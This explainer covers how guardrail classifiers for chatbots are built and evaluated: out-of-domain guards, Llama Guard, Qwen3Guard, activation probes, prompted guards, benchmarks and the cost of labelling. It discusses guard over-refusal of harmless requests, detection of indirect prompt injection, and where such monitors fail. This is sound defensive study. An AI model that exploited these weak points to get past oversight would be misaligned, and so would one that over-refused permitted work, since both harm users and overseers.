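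The team then fine-tuned a small language model so that the embedding of each in-domain question pointed in a direction assigned to its cluster, while the embeddings of out-of-domain questions pointed at right angles to all seven directions. A new question scores highly if it clearly belongs to one cluster and its embedding lines up with the assigned directions. The team set the threshold so that 95% of the in-domain training questions passed.

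The method therefore needs no hand-made subject labels, but it needs out-of-domain questions for training. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as logistic regression on principal components, often did better.

### Judging the response together with its question

A distance-based guard faces further problems when it checks responses instead of prompts. Responses are usually longer, and one embedding has to represent the whole text. If the chatbot spends four paragraphs on a tax question and then recommends a diet, the embedding may stay close to the centre of a tax cluster, and the guard would miss the diet advice. The guard could check each paragraph separately, but then it could also flag harmless text such as "I hope that helps", which isn't close to any tax subject.

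A guard that embeds only the response also can't distinguish the good "Once a year" from the bad one. Embedding the prompt and response as a single text would move the exchange about showers away from the tax centres, but the in-domain examples then have to be pairs of prompts and responses too.

A guard that uses a joint embedding of the question and response can also miss an off-topic answer. If the user writes a long question about tax and the chatbot replies with one line about football, most of the text is still about tax, so the embedding may stay close to the tax centres. The guard could also measure the response separately and block it if either distance is too large. This would catch the football answer, but it might also block "Once a year" as an answer about tax reports, because that response is far from the tax centres on its own. The developer would need labelled pairs of both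 kinds to learn which error is more common.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues collected some evidence about responses by instructing a chatbot to answer every question and having people rate its answers from 1 to 5. For relevance, answers to in-domain questions about COVID-19 averaged 4.71, and answers to out-of-domain questions averaged 4.37. For correctness, the averages were 4.43 and 4.38, a difference that could be due to chance. A guard that checked only for factual errors would therefore have been unlikely to tell the two groups apart.

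### Three domains and seven kinds of outsider

*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) tested what guards can learn without any outside data. In its benchmark, GQR-Bench, a guard must send each prompt to a chatbot for law, finance or health, or refuse it.

The guards learned from about 9,600 questions per domain. The test set contains 9,000 new questions from the same three domains and 13,457 texts from seven outside datasets. Five consist of abusive or hateful text, three in English, one in Danish and one in Slovak. The other two contain ordinary questions, one about machine learning and one about general knowledge.

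An ordinary classifier is poorly suited to this task because it has to choose one of the three domains. It gives each domain a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a love poem gets −2 for law and −6 for both finance and health, so it doesn't look much like any of them. The usual conversion, called softmax, gives law a probability of

e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 96%,

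simply because law is the least bad match.

A one-against-the-rest classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each domain, here law, finance and health. It converts each raw score *s* independently, using 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The poem gets 12% for law and 0.2% for each of the others. The guard refuses the poem because no domain reaches the 50% threshold.

This approach uses no data from outside the three domains, but each domain supplies negative examples for the other two. For example, the law classifier learns that questions about loans and headaches aren't about law. A company that only covers tax would have to get its negative examples from somewhere else.

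To rank the guards, Šléher and colleagues combine the share of in-domain questions sent to the right place, *A*ᵢₙ, with the share of outside texts refused, *A*ₒᵤₜ, in a harmonic mean:

score = 2 *A*ᵢₙ *A*ₒᵤₜ / (*A*ᵢₙ + *A*ₒᵤₜ).

The harmonic mean of two shares is low if either share is low. The small Llama-3.2 model refused 99.8% of outside texts but sent only 26.4% of in-domain questions to the right place. The ordinary average of these shares is 63%, while their harmonic mean is 42%.

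| Guard | Inside, correct | Outside, refused | Score | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, instructed | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructed | 95.7% | 87.9% | 91.6% | 667 ms |
| WideMLP | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7% | 3.6 ms |
| SVM on embeddings | 99.4% | 71.2% | 82.9% | 1.5 ms |
| XGBoost on embeddings | 98.8% | 68.7% | 81.0% | 22 ms |
| fastText | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1% | 0.09 ms |
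| Semantic Router | 90.0% | 42.5% | 57.7% | 35 ms |
| XGBoost on word weights | 34.8% | 84.5% | 49.3% | 22 ms |
| SVM on word weights | 34.4% | 55.3% | 42.4% | 3.5 ms |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 19.7% | 33.0% | 8.8 ms |

WideMLP is a small neural network whose input records which words a question contains but not their order. fastText averages the embeddings of words and word fragments, then applies logistic regression. Both are far faster than the language models, and WideMLP comes within four points of the best score.

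That score depends heavily on a threshold of 0.99. At 0.75, WideMLP handled 93.7% of in-domain questions correctly but refused only 73.3% of outside texts. The training and validation data contained no outside texts, so only the test results could show that 0.99 gave the better balance, and a company without outside examples wouldn't have known which threshold to pick.

At 0.99, WideMLP also refused or misdirected 15.5% of in-domain questions. If all of those errors were refusals and 1% of real questions were off-topic, only about 6% of its refusals would be correct.

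The comparison with language models also depends on how the benchmark weights its datasets. It gives all seven equal weight, although the machine-learning set has 128 questions and the largest hate-speech set has 5,935. Llama-3.1 refused 46% of the machine-learning questions but over 90% of every other set. If every out-of-domain text counted equally, Llama's lead over WideMLP would grow from four points to seven.

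But a company that mostly worries about ordinary off-topic questions might still prefer WideMLP. It refused 94% of the machine-learning questions and 99% of the general-knowledge ones, where Llama-3.1 refused 91%.

With embeddings, the SVM and XGBoost (the boosted trees from the previous section) were excellent on questions from the three domains, but they refused only about 60% of the general-knowledge questions. With word weights, they got about a third of in-domain questions right, roughly what they would get by recognising just one of the three domains. WideMLP did far better with word weights, so the problem is probably how the study set up the other two classifiers.

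A guard can separate familiar domains almost perfectly and still accept most questions from other domains. ModernBERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned for the task, did both, and it didn't refuse any of the machine-learning questions.

Semantic Router is closest to the basic distance method. It compares a question with a few examples per domain and uses a similarity threshold of 0.5. It refused 97% of the general-knowledge questions but at most 40% of any set of abusive texts. Šléher and colleagues attribute its weak results to the lack of off-topic training examples, but WideMLP had none either. The small number of examples and the fixed threshold may also have contributed.

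They also tested two versions of Llama Guard. Because these are meant to detect unsafe content, they unsurprisingly refused at most 2.3% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the machine-learning ones. The study reports that the two versions accepted only 22.56% and 34.21% of in-domain questions, but these figures are identical to their average scores on the outside texts and are probably a copying error.

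### One threshold for two jobs

Guards like WideMLP use the same score to decide where a question belongs and whether to refuse it. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) measures the two abilities separately in decision models, which return a probability for each of a developer's listed options without writing any text. One test used 600 requests that each matched one of 150 options and 200 that matched none.

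Rafe and Das used AUC to measure how well the probability of each model's top option separated in-scope requests from out-of-scope ones. In a separate analysis, they chose a threshold using other data and measured how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

A good result on the first measure doesn't guarantee that one threshold will do both jobs. Suppose a model gives 100 out-of-scope requests top probabilities below 0.70 and 100 in-scope requests top probabilities above 0.72. The AUC is a perfect 1, and a threshold of 0.71 refuses exactly the right requests. But the model may still choose the wrong option for some in-scope requests:

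| Top probability | In-scope requests | Correct option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 to 0.85 | 40 | 20 |
| Above 0.85 | 60 | 57 |

With a threshold of 0.71, 23% of accepted requests are sent to the wrong option. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduces this to 5%, but the guard then rejects 40 valid requests, 20 of which it would have handled correctly. The developer could use two thresholds, refusing requests below 0.71 and sending those between 0.71 and 0.85 to staff. The developer needs out-of-scope examples to set the lower threshold and in-scope examples labelled with the correct option to set the upper one.

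## How is a language model made into a guard?

A distance-based guard has trouble detecting that "Once a year" suits a question about tax reports but not one about showers. A language model can process the question, the answer and a description of what the deployer allows together. Developers can turn a language model into a guard by training it further on labelled examples (fine-tuning) or by giving it a written policy. They can also attach a small classifier, called a probe, to the model that runs the chatbot.

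### A one-word verdict

Many guard models follow the pattern of Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started from the smallest version of Llama 2 and fine-tuned it to classify both prompts and responses. For responses, the method works like this:

1. The developer writes a numbered list of categories and describes what belongs in each. Llama Guard has six, including criminal planning and self-harm.
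2. A fixed template combines the list, the user's prompt, the chatbot's response and an instruction to assess the response.
3. The correct verdict follows, as the text that the model should write next. It is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line names the violated categories.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make this verdict more probable, then moves on to the next examples.

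To judge prompts, the developer only has to change the wording of the instruction.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, which makes it easy to measure how wrong a verdict is. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard.) The usual measure is cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln *p*,

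where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word.

| Probability of the correct word | Loss |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| 1% | 4.61 |

The loss is far higher for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. This helps when the label is right, but it also lets a wrongly labelled response have a large effect on the model. The loss depends only on the verdict, so it is equally low whether the model applied the definitions or relied on a shortcut, a feature that happens to go with the label in the training data.

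In use, the guard's score is the probability that its first word is "unsafe", counting only "safe" and "unsafe" as options. If the model gives "unsafe" 30%, "safe" 60% and all other words 10%, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or 33%. The guard has to generate only one word to produce this score.

Llama Guard's developers trained it on three-quarters of a collection of 13,997 prompts with responses and used the rest for testing. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset, and one of Meta's models wrote the responses, some complying and some refusing. Meta's red team, whose job is to provoke harmful output, labelled each prompt and each response separately.

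A model trained this way could memorise the six categories and ignore the list in the template. To discourage this, Inan and colleagues removed random categories from the list when the example didn't violate them. In other cases they removed every category the example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers.

A deployer can therefore edit the list without retraining. On prompts that OpenAI had labelled by its own definitions, giving Llama Guard OpenAI's categories raised its score from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. (The score is the area under a curve of precision against recall, and 1 is perfect.)

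Those were still categories of harm. A tax company could add "answers about subjects other than tax" to the list, but Llama Guard was not trained on anything like it. The company would have to test the guard on the new category, and perhaps fine-tune it on the company's own responses.

Llama Guard scored 0.953 on responses from its own test set, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.769. Llama Guard had an advantage in this comparison because the same people labelled its training and test examples using the same definitions, while OpenAI's service followed different ones.

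### Newer guards and what they label

IBM's guard models use a similar template but present one definition at a time, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They made up to seven passes through the training data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the validation set, which limits overfitting. To compute the score, they add up the probabilities of different forms of each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes".

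Besides detecting harm, Granite Guardian can check whether a response answers the question and whether the documents that the chatbot retrieved support it. The first of these checks could catch the one-line reply about football to a long question about tax, which a joint embedding might miss. It wouldn't stop a love poem that the user had asked for, because the poem answers the request. To block such a poem, the deployer still needs a definition of the domain.

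The training data included 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses, each labelled by three people, plus examples written by language models. To choose the last batch for people to label, Padhi and colleagues ran an unfinished version of the guard on unlabelled pairs and picked 1,000 responses for which "Yes" and "No" were about equally likely, so that people would spend their time on the examples that were hardest for the guard to classify.

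The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training on a much larger scale. The dataset had over 1.19 million examples, 59% of them responses. Models with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, so the team got many of its unsafe responses from models without that training. The dataset also included the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

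Most of the labelling was automated. Several Qwen models voted on each example, and their combined labels had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9 on a human-labelled set.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that one deployer might allow and another might block. A guard trained on more safe examples labels fewer borderline cases unsafe, and the team used this effect to find controversial content. The team split the data in half, trained guards on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples from one half, and used them to label the other half. If the guards gave an example different labels, the team marked it controversial.

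A deployer can block controversial content (strict mode) or allow it (loose mode). The choice greatly affects the guard's scores on prompts, because test sets use different definitions of "unsafe". On Aegis, the 4-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 90.8 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it had 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

The largest Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 on English prompts, ahead of the best earlier guard at 87.0, but that average uses whichever mode did better on each test set. Either mode alone averages about 86. On English responses, strict mode alone averages 83.6, which is still ahead of the best earlier guard at 79.9. Model size made little difference on responses. With the better mode on each test set, the version with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 82.0 and the one with 8 billion averaged 83.9.

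### Stopping a response halfway

These guards normally read a finished response, so the user either waits for the check or sees unchecked text. One alternative is to check the response after every 32 tokens as it is generated. But if the guard rereads from the start each time, a 320-token response takes ten checks, and the guard reads 1,760 tokens in total.

A second version of Qwen3Guard avoids the rereading. It uses a small classification layer on top of the language model to give a label after every token, instead of writing a verdict. It reuses the work already done on earlier tokens, so it processes the 320 tokens only once. A response is stopped only when two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe or controversial, so that a single stray label isn't enough.

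Training this version requires a label for every token, and the team had labels only for whole responses. It located the point where an unsafe response turns bad in three steps:

1. Several language models continue the response from each token onwards, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard judges the results. The token is a candidate if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial.
2. A larger Qwen model reads only the text up to that token and judges whether it is already unsafe.
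3. The first token that meets both conditions marks the turning point. It and everything after it get the label of the whole response, and everything before it counts as safe.

The second step is there because harmless text can have harmful continuations. For example, "You can lower your tax bill by" is harmless, even if the models used in the first step mostly complete it with advice on fraud.

Average F1 on English responses was only two to three points lower than with the ordinary version. In about 86% of 813 test responses, the guard raised its first flag within the sentence that people had marked as the turning point. The team had removed the responses on which its annotators disagreed, so the figure would probably be lower on real traffic. The user may also read part of the bad sentence before the guard stops it.

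### Using the chatbot's own calculations

Even the token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard is a second model that has to process the whole conversation, which the chatbot's model has already processed. For every token the chatbot's model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which contain a good deal of information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input.

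The simplest kind, a linear probe, applies logistic regression to the activations:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)).

Here *h* is the list of activations. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leaves the chatbot's model unchanged. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes like this to detect malicious prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, *h* has 4,096 numbers, so training sets only 4,097 values, compared with billions for a fine-tuned guard.

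Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the language model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on 46 layers of a large model, with 4,096 activations in each, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 billion, over 5,000 times as many, by the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter.

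The saving in practice is smaller but still large. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes with set-ups that run a separate guard before the main model. Even one of the more elaborate probes was more than twice as fast as the set-up with the smallest guard. The systems with probes used 6.5 to 7.0 GB of memory, compared with 8.0 to 22.8 GB for those with separate guards.

A deployer can also use a probe to decide which responses a slower guard should read. Suppose the tax company sets its probe to pass on 98% of out-of-domain responses and 5% of good ones. The slower guard then blocks 95% of the bad responses it receives and 2% of the good ones. With 10,000 responses and a base rate of 1%, the results are:

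| | Out-of-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 9,900 |
| Passed on by the probe | 98 | 495 |
| Blocked by the slower guard | 93 | 10 |

The slower guard reads only 6% of the traffic, and precision is about 90%. These numbers are probably optimistic, because the good responses that the probe sends to the slower guard will be the ones that look most like bad ones, and the slower guard may also tend to misclassify them. It also can't catch the two bad responses that the probe missed.

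Anthropic uses an arrangement like this. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, summarises the company's published figures. Anthropic's earlier pair of separate guards added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In its newer system, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a guard model. Anthropic estimates that this system adds about 1%.

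A company that rents its chatbot's model from another firm usually can't probe it, because it can't see the activations. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside it and probing that instead, but this gives up much of the saving. Replacing the chatbot's model also means retraining the probe, because a different model has different activations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting misuse, found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on very long ones. It suggests training probes on the model's outputs as future work.

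In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) trained guards on outputs, using models that accept both images and text. They argue that a guard trained to recognise harmful prompts blocks too much, because the chatbot often responds to such prompts with a refusal or a warning. Their classifiers therefore count an exchange as harmful only if the response is harmful. Language models supplied the labels.

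Only a few words in a response may show that it is harmful, so Li and Zhan's classifier learns how much weight to give each token's activations before combining them. They trained one classifier per layer, kept those that did well on the validation set and combined their predictions by voting. They say that this matched other guards on safety while refusing far fewer harmless requests. They also present it as a way to detect harm before the response is written, but the classifier they define takes the activations of the response's tokens as input, so it is unclear how early it could intervene.

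### A written policy and no training

A deployer can skip training and give a general-purpose language model a policy to apply. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, one policy defines its terms, lists what to block and what to allow, gives six examples with the correct verdicts, and specifies the format of the answer. The tax company's policy might block personal investment advice but allow explanations of how the tax office treats dividends.

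The company needs no labelled responses to start. If it begins selling payroll software, it can add a line to the policy the same day. It can also fix mistakes by editing the policy, as Pal and colleagues did at Uber.

Using a language model as a guard without fine-tuning it has become much more practical since 2023. When Inan and colleagues asked Llama 2 for verdicts this way, its output was too malformed to score. The later Llama-3.1 8B, given only an instruction, came first in the ranking by Šléher and colleagues.

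Some newer guards combine training with an editable policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the deployer's policy as an instruction and reasons about it before giving a verdict. This makes it more flexible than a guard with a fixed list, but slower, because it generates its reasoning one token at a time. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's internal version is slow enough that smaller classifiers first select which content it checks, and it sometimes runs in the background so users don't have to wait.

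A general model can be slow even without reasoning, as GPT-4o was in the tests by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, and every call includes the full policy. Artificial Analysis points out that delay is a bigger problem for responses than for prompts. A system can check the prompt while the chatbot generates its answer, but it may have to hold back the answer until the guard has checked it.

### Four wordings, four different guards

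A small change in wording can also make a prompted model behave very differently as a guard. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of an instruction to detect malicious prompts and tested them on 10,054 prompts, none of them chatbot responses. The malicious ones were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text that the model will read, such as an email. The last row of the table shows a linear probe on the same model. The probe was trained without examples from the dataset under test.

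| Guard | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Instruction that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Instruction with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Instruction to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Linear probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

The security analyst instruction has the highest recall, but it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. If 1% of prompts were malicious, fewer than 5% of its blocks would be correct, compared with about 32% for the instruction that names the attack. However, the latter would miss three-quarters of the attacks.

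The wording of the instruction affected how accurate the model was, not just how strict. Naming the attack more than doubled recall compared with the basic instruction and also reduced false positives. A fifth version, which asked the model to reason first, failed on all the malicious prompts because the output was cut off before it reached a verdict.

Fomin writes that a prompted guard gives a single fixed result for each instruction, while a developer can adjust the threshold of a probe. But a developer could also set a threshold for a prompted guard built on an open model like Llama, by using the probability of the verdict word as a score, as Llama Guard does. This would be harder with a rented model that returns only text.

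The results come from one small 2024 model and one kind of attack, so they don't show that larger or newer models are equally sensitive. With the basic instruction, the model did much better on an easier task, catching 85.8% of openly harmful requests. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of those with slightly fewer false positives, as expected of a model trained for that purpose.

But the test weakens the claim that a prompted guard needs no labels. A developer who wrote only one of these instructions would need labelled examples to find out whether it caught 11% of attacks or 93%, just as they would with hand-written rules.

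### Comparing trained and prompted guards

Artificial Analysis compared fine-tuned guards, guards that take a policy, and two general models given a short instruction. Each classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. The firm says it carried out the analysis independently, but it partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards in the test.

The test gave each guard that takes a policy one broad text and used it unchanged on all three datasets. This treats the guards evenly, but it doesn't test the main advantage of a policy, which is that a deployer can adapt it to a particular definition of unsafe content. The results for Qwen3Guard show how much these definitions can differ between datasets. Because each guard got only one wording, a good result may also be due to the wording rather than the model. The test also didn't score any responses, so a company that wants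 to check its chatbot's answers has to run its own comparison.

The British government considered doing so for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about public services. Its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), explains that testers had provoked problematic answers which the team didn't think it could prevent by changing the chatbot's instructions. It therefore decided to check the answers with a guard and considered three designs:

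| Design | Expected advantages | Expected drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Slower, more expensive, more likely to hit usage limits |
| One call with all the rules in a single prompt | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the complex prompt might fail |
| A fine-tuned model | Accurate and tailored to the task | Needs a large training set and retraining, and costs more to run |

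The team chose a single call to GPT-4o after each answer. It reported that this approach had good accuracy in testing and cost less than its trials of separate calls and its early work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5, but the deadline for a live pilot was also a major reason for the choice. The record contains no accuracy figures, and according to it, "no evidence based comparison will be available" without a fine-tuned model. The team therefore never fully tested the accuracy it expected from fine-tuning.

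The choice was reasonable for a closed pilot, where the team considered missed bad answers acceptable. The team was more worried about false positives, which would make the chatbot less useful, and planned to measure them once the guard was live. It hadn't yet studied whether the order of the rules in the prompt affected the verdicts.

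## How many labelled responses does a guard need, and what do they cost?

The GOV.UK team's *Output guardrails* lists the need for a large training set as a drawback of fine-tuning, but doesn't say how large. Published guards offer little guidance because their training sets vary so much in size. Rzepka and colleagues used 172 questions, Llama Guard was trained on about 10,500 examples, and Qwen3Guard's dataset had over 1.19 million.

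The number of labelled responses a guard needs depends on how varied each class is, how rare bad responses are and how low the error rate has to be. It also depends on what the labels are for, since a deployer needs separate labelled responses to train the guard, set its threshold and test it.

### Labels for training, thresholds and tests

Training examples have to cover the variety within each class. Love poems are fairly alike, so a few dozen might train the tax company's guard to recognise most other love poems. Wrong tax advice takes many more forms, and a hundred examples about income tax may not help the guard recognise wrong advice about inheritance tax. The proportion of bad responses in the training data doesn't have to match real traffic, so the company can add as many as it can find.

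A threshold depends mainly on the acceptable responses that score highest. If the company wants a false positive rate of 0.1% and has 1,000 acceptable responses in its validation set, it can block only one of them, so one or two possibly odd responses determine the threshold. With 10,000 it can block ten, but the true rate could still plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

For testing, a little probability theory gives the minimum number. If a guard's true false positive rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen acceptable responses is

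(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A guard with a false positive rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of classifying 3,000 acceptable responses without an error. If a guard does this, its false positive rate is therefore below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the rate after *n* responses without an error is about 3/*n*.

If the guard makes even one error, 3,000 responses are no longer enough to support the claim. The company needs about 4,700 responses with one error and about 6,300 with two. A guard also needs a true error rate well below 0.1% to pass reliably. At a true rate of 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 responses without an error.

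A guard's recall has to be measured on bad responses. If the guard catches 95% of 500 bad responses, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With 50 bad responses, it is about 6 points.

If only 0.1% of the chatbot's responses are bad, a person has to read about 500,000 to find 500 bad ones by random sampling. The next table assumes that a person needs 30 seconds per response.

| Task | Responses | People per response | Hours of work |
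|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a false positive rate below 0.1% | 3,000 | 1 | 25 |
| Label a dataset of 20,000 | 20,000 | 5 | 833 |
| Find 500 bad responses at random | 500,000 | 1 | 4,167 |

At $25 an hour, the five-person job costs about $20,800 in wages. Specialists cost more, and long responses take more than 30 seconds to read.

A rough filter reduces the number of responses people must read to find bad ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses is bad, and a word list selects 2% of traffic that contains 80% of the bad responses. One in 25 of the selected responses is then bad, so finding 500 takes 12,500 readings, or 104 hours at 30 seconds each. But a guard tested only on these responses may look better than it is, because the set contains none of the bad responses that the word list missed.

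Berlin and Swanda's method addresses this problem in principle by also sampling presumably clean conversations and weighting the results. At such a low base rate, though, a sample of 1,000 presumably clean responses would probably contain no missed bad responses. If one did turn up, it would represent about 0.1% of all traffic, as much as all the bad responses combined, so the estimate of recall would be very unstable.

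### A learning curve for a guard

A learning curve shows how a guard's score changes with the number of training examples. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien of NVIDIA measured a learning curve for guards that judge both prompts and responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The examples came from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset labelled partly by people and partly by language models. They gave each example and its correct label to a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the reasoning.

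For each training size, the team drew four random subsets and trained a guard on each. The table gives the average F1 score, with the standard deviation across the four subsets in brackets.

| Training examples | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.726 (0.029) | 0.773 (0.009) | 0.746 (0.016) |
| 1,000 | 0.779 (0.006) | 0.780 (0.009) | 0.780 (0.003) |
| 2,500 | 0.840 (0.004) | 0.812 (0.006) | 0.828 (0.004) |
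| 5,000 | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.827 (0.007) | 0.840 (0.005) |
| Full dataset | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.841 |

Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that performance levels off at 5,000 examples. The score on prompts did, but the score on responses was still rising slightly. On a second dataset, Aegis 2.0, training on the full set instead of 5,000 examples raised the response score from 0.828 to 0.852, while the prompt score fell from 0.851 to 0.842. Averaging the two scores hides much of the gain, so a company that wants to check responses shouldn't assume that 5,000 examples are enough.

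The low scores at the top of the table are also partly due to short training. With 500 examples, the guard did worse overall than Llama-3.1 8B without fine-tuning, which scored 0.774. Every guard in the table made the same number of passes through its examples, so those with 500 examples got a tenth as much training as those with 5,000. A guard trained on 500 examples for 50 passes scored 0.828. A developer with few labels should therefore try training for longer before paying for more labels.

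The team says the written reasoning lets the guards learn from so few examples. A guard trained on the full dataset without reasoning scored 0.832, slightly less than the one trained with reasoning. But the comparison includes no guard trained without reasoning on the smaller subsets, and such a guard might also have levelled off early.

A developer can draw a learning curve for their own guard by training it on, say, 250, 500 and 1,000 examples and checking whether the score is still rising on the validation set. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* tried to predict the rest of the curve from its beginning. This 2025 study concerned chest X-rays, and it fitted the formula

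score(*n*) = *α* − *βn*^−*γ*,

where *n* is the number of examples, *α* is the level at which the score flattens out, and *β* and *γ* determine how fast it gets there. The slope of the curve at 50 examples correlated strongly with the final score.

The NVIDIA results suggest caution about doing this with guards. Under the formula, each doubling of the data brings a smaller gain than the one before. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples added only 0.007 to the score on responses, so the formula would have predicted less than 0.80 at 5,000 examples, but the actual score was 0.827. The small early gain may have been due to chance, since scores at those sizes varied by about 0.009 between subsets.

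### Large totals and thin categories

A dataset can be large and still contain very few examples of a particular problem. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 labelled responses for Llama Guard, and almost half of them were safe. The table shows the rest, together with how well the finished guard detected each category in responses. (The score is again the area under a curve of precision against recall.)

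| Category | Labelled responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 4,292 | 0.933 |
| Violence and hate | 1,909 | 0.835 |
| Drugs and other controlled substances | 581 | 0.922 |
| Sexual content | 347 | 0.787 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 222 | 0.716 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 96 | 0.943 |

There were also just 89 self-harm prompts. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, cite both numbers as counts out of a fine-tuning set of about 10,200 examples. But the counts in Meta's table are from before a quarter of the data was set aside for testing, which would leave about 67 prompts and 72 responses about self-harm for training.

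The number of examples in a category did not predict its score well. Self-harm had the fewest examples and the highest score, while violence and hate had 20 times as many and scored much lower. This may be because harmful responses about self-harm are more alike than violent or hateful ones. But the test set would have contained only about 24 harmful responses about self-harm, so the score is unreliable. If a guard catches 22 out of 24 harmful responses, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 99%.

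Adding data at random is an expensive way to get more examples for a category that has few. To get another 96 self-harm responses this way, Meta would have had to label about 14,000 more examples, including thousands about criminal planning that the guard probably didn't need.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how different kinds of training example affected a guard for finance, medicine and law. Of the guard's 56,653 examples, 19,907 dealt with those fields. Training without these lowered F1 on specialised prompts from 93.3% to 85.3%, but on specialised responses only from 92.7% to 92.0%. Harmful responses may have been easier to recognise because they complied with harmful requests, and a guard can learn to detect such compliance from general examples.

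Leaving out the 27,887 examples from datasets of human-written prompts, about half the training set, had almost the opposite effect. The score on specialised prompts didn't fall, but the average on public tests of responses dropped from 78.5% to 73.9%.

### When people disagree about a label

If two people label the same responses, the share on which they agree can be misleadingly high. When each of them blocks a random 5% of responses, they agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, mostly because both allow nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

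*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the two people agree on 96% of responses, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58.

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, used kappa to measure how closely labellers of Google ads agreed on an easier and a harder task. Experts agreed with each other at 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. Crowdworkers, who are cheaper, agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41. A guard trained on cheap labels may therefore learn a different policy from the one the experts intended.

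To get cleaner labels for a self-harm detector, Zhang and Ren had five people label each response and kept only those on which all five agreed. This removes careless mistakes, but it also removes most of the hard cases. Suppose 90% of responses are easy and each person labels them correctly 99% of the time, while 10% are hard and each person labels them correctly 70% of the time. If people make mistakes independently, all five agree on 95% of the easy responses but only 17% of the hard ones. Hard cases then make up about 2% of the remaining data instead of 10%.

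A guard tested on the remaining data will seem more accurate than it is. If it misclassifies 1% of easy responses and 30% of hard ones, its true error rate is 3.9%, but the test will measure about 1.6%. The company has also paid for five labels on every response it discards.

A majority vote keeps every response and labels about 84% of the hard ones correctly in this example. Developers can also train the guard on the share of votes, so a response that three of five people would block gets a label of 0.6. For testing, the company can report the guard's results on disputed responses separately, which shows how much of its accuracy comes from easy cases.

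Choi and colleagues had three language models choose a category for each example and kept the example only if at least two agreed. This excluded 4.8% of the specialised examples. If all three models labelled a response harmful but each chose a different category of harm, the team discarded it, even though the finished guard only has to separate safe from unsafe. People with banking experience then reviewed the labels in the financial part of the test set. Kappa between their labels and the original ones was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses, but reviewing existing labels tends to produce higher agreement than labelling from scratch.

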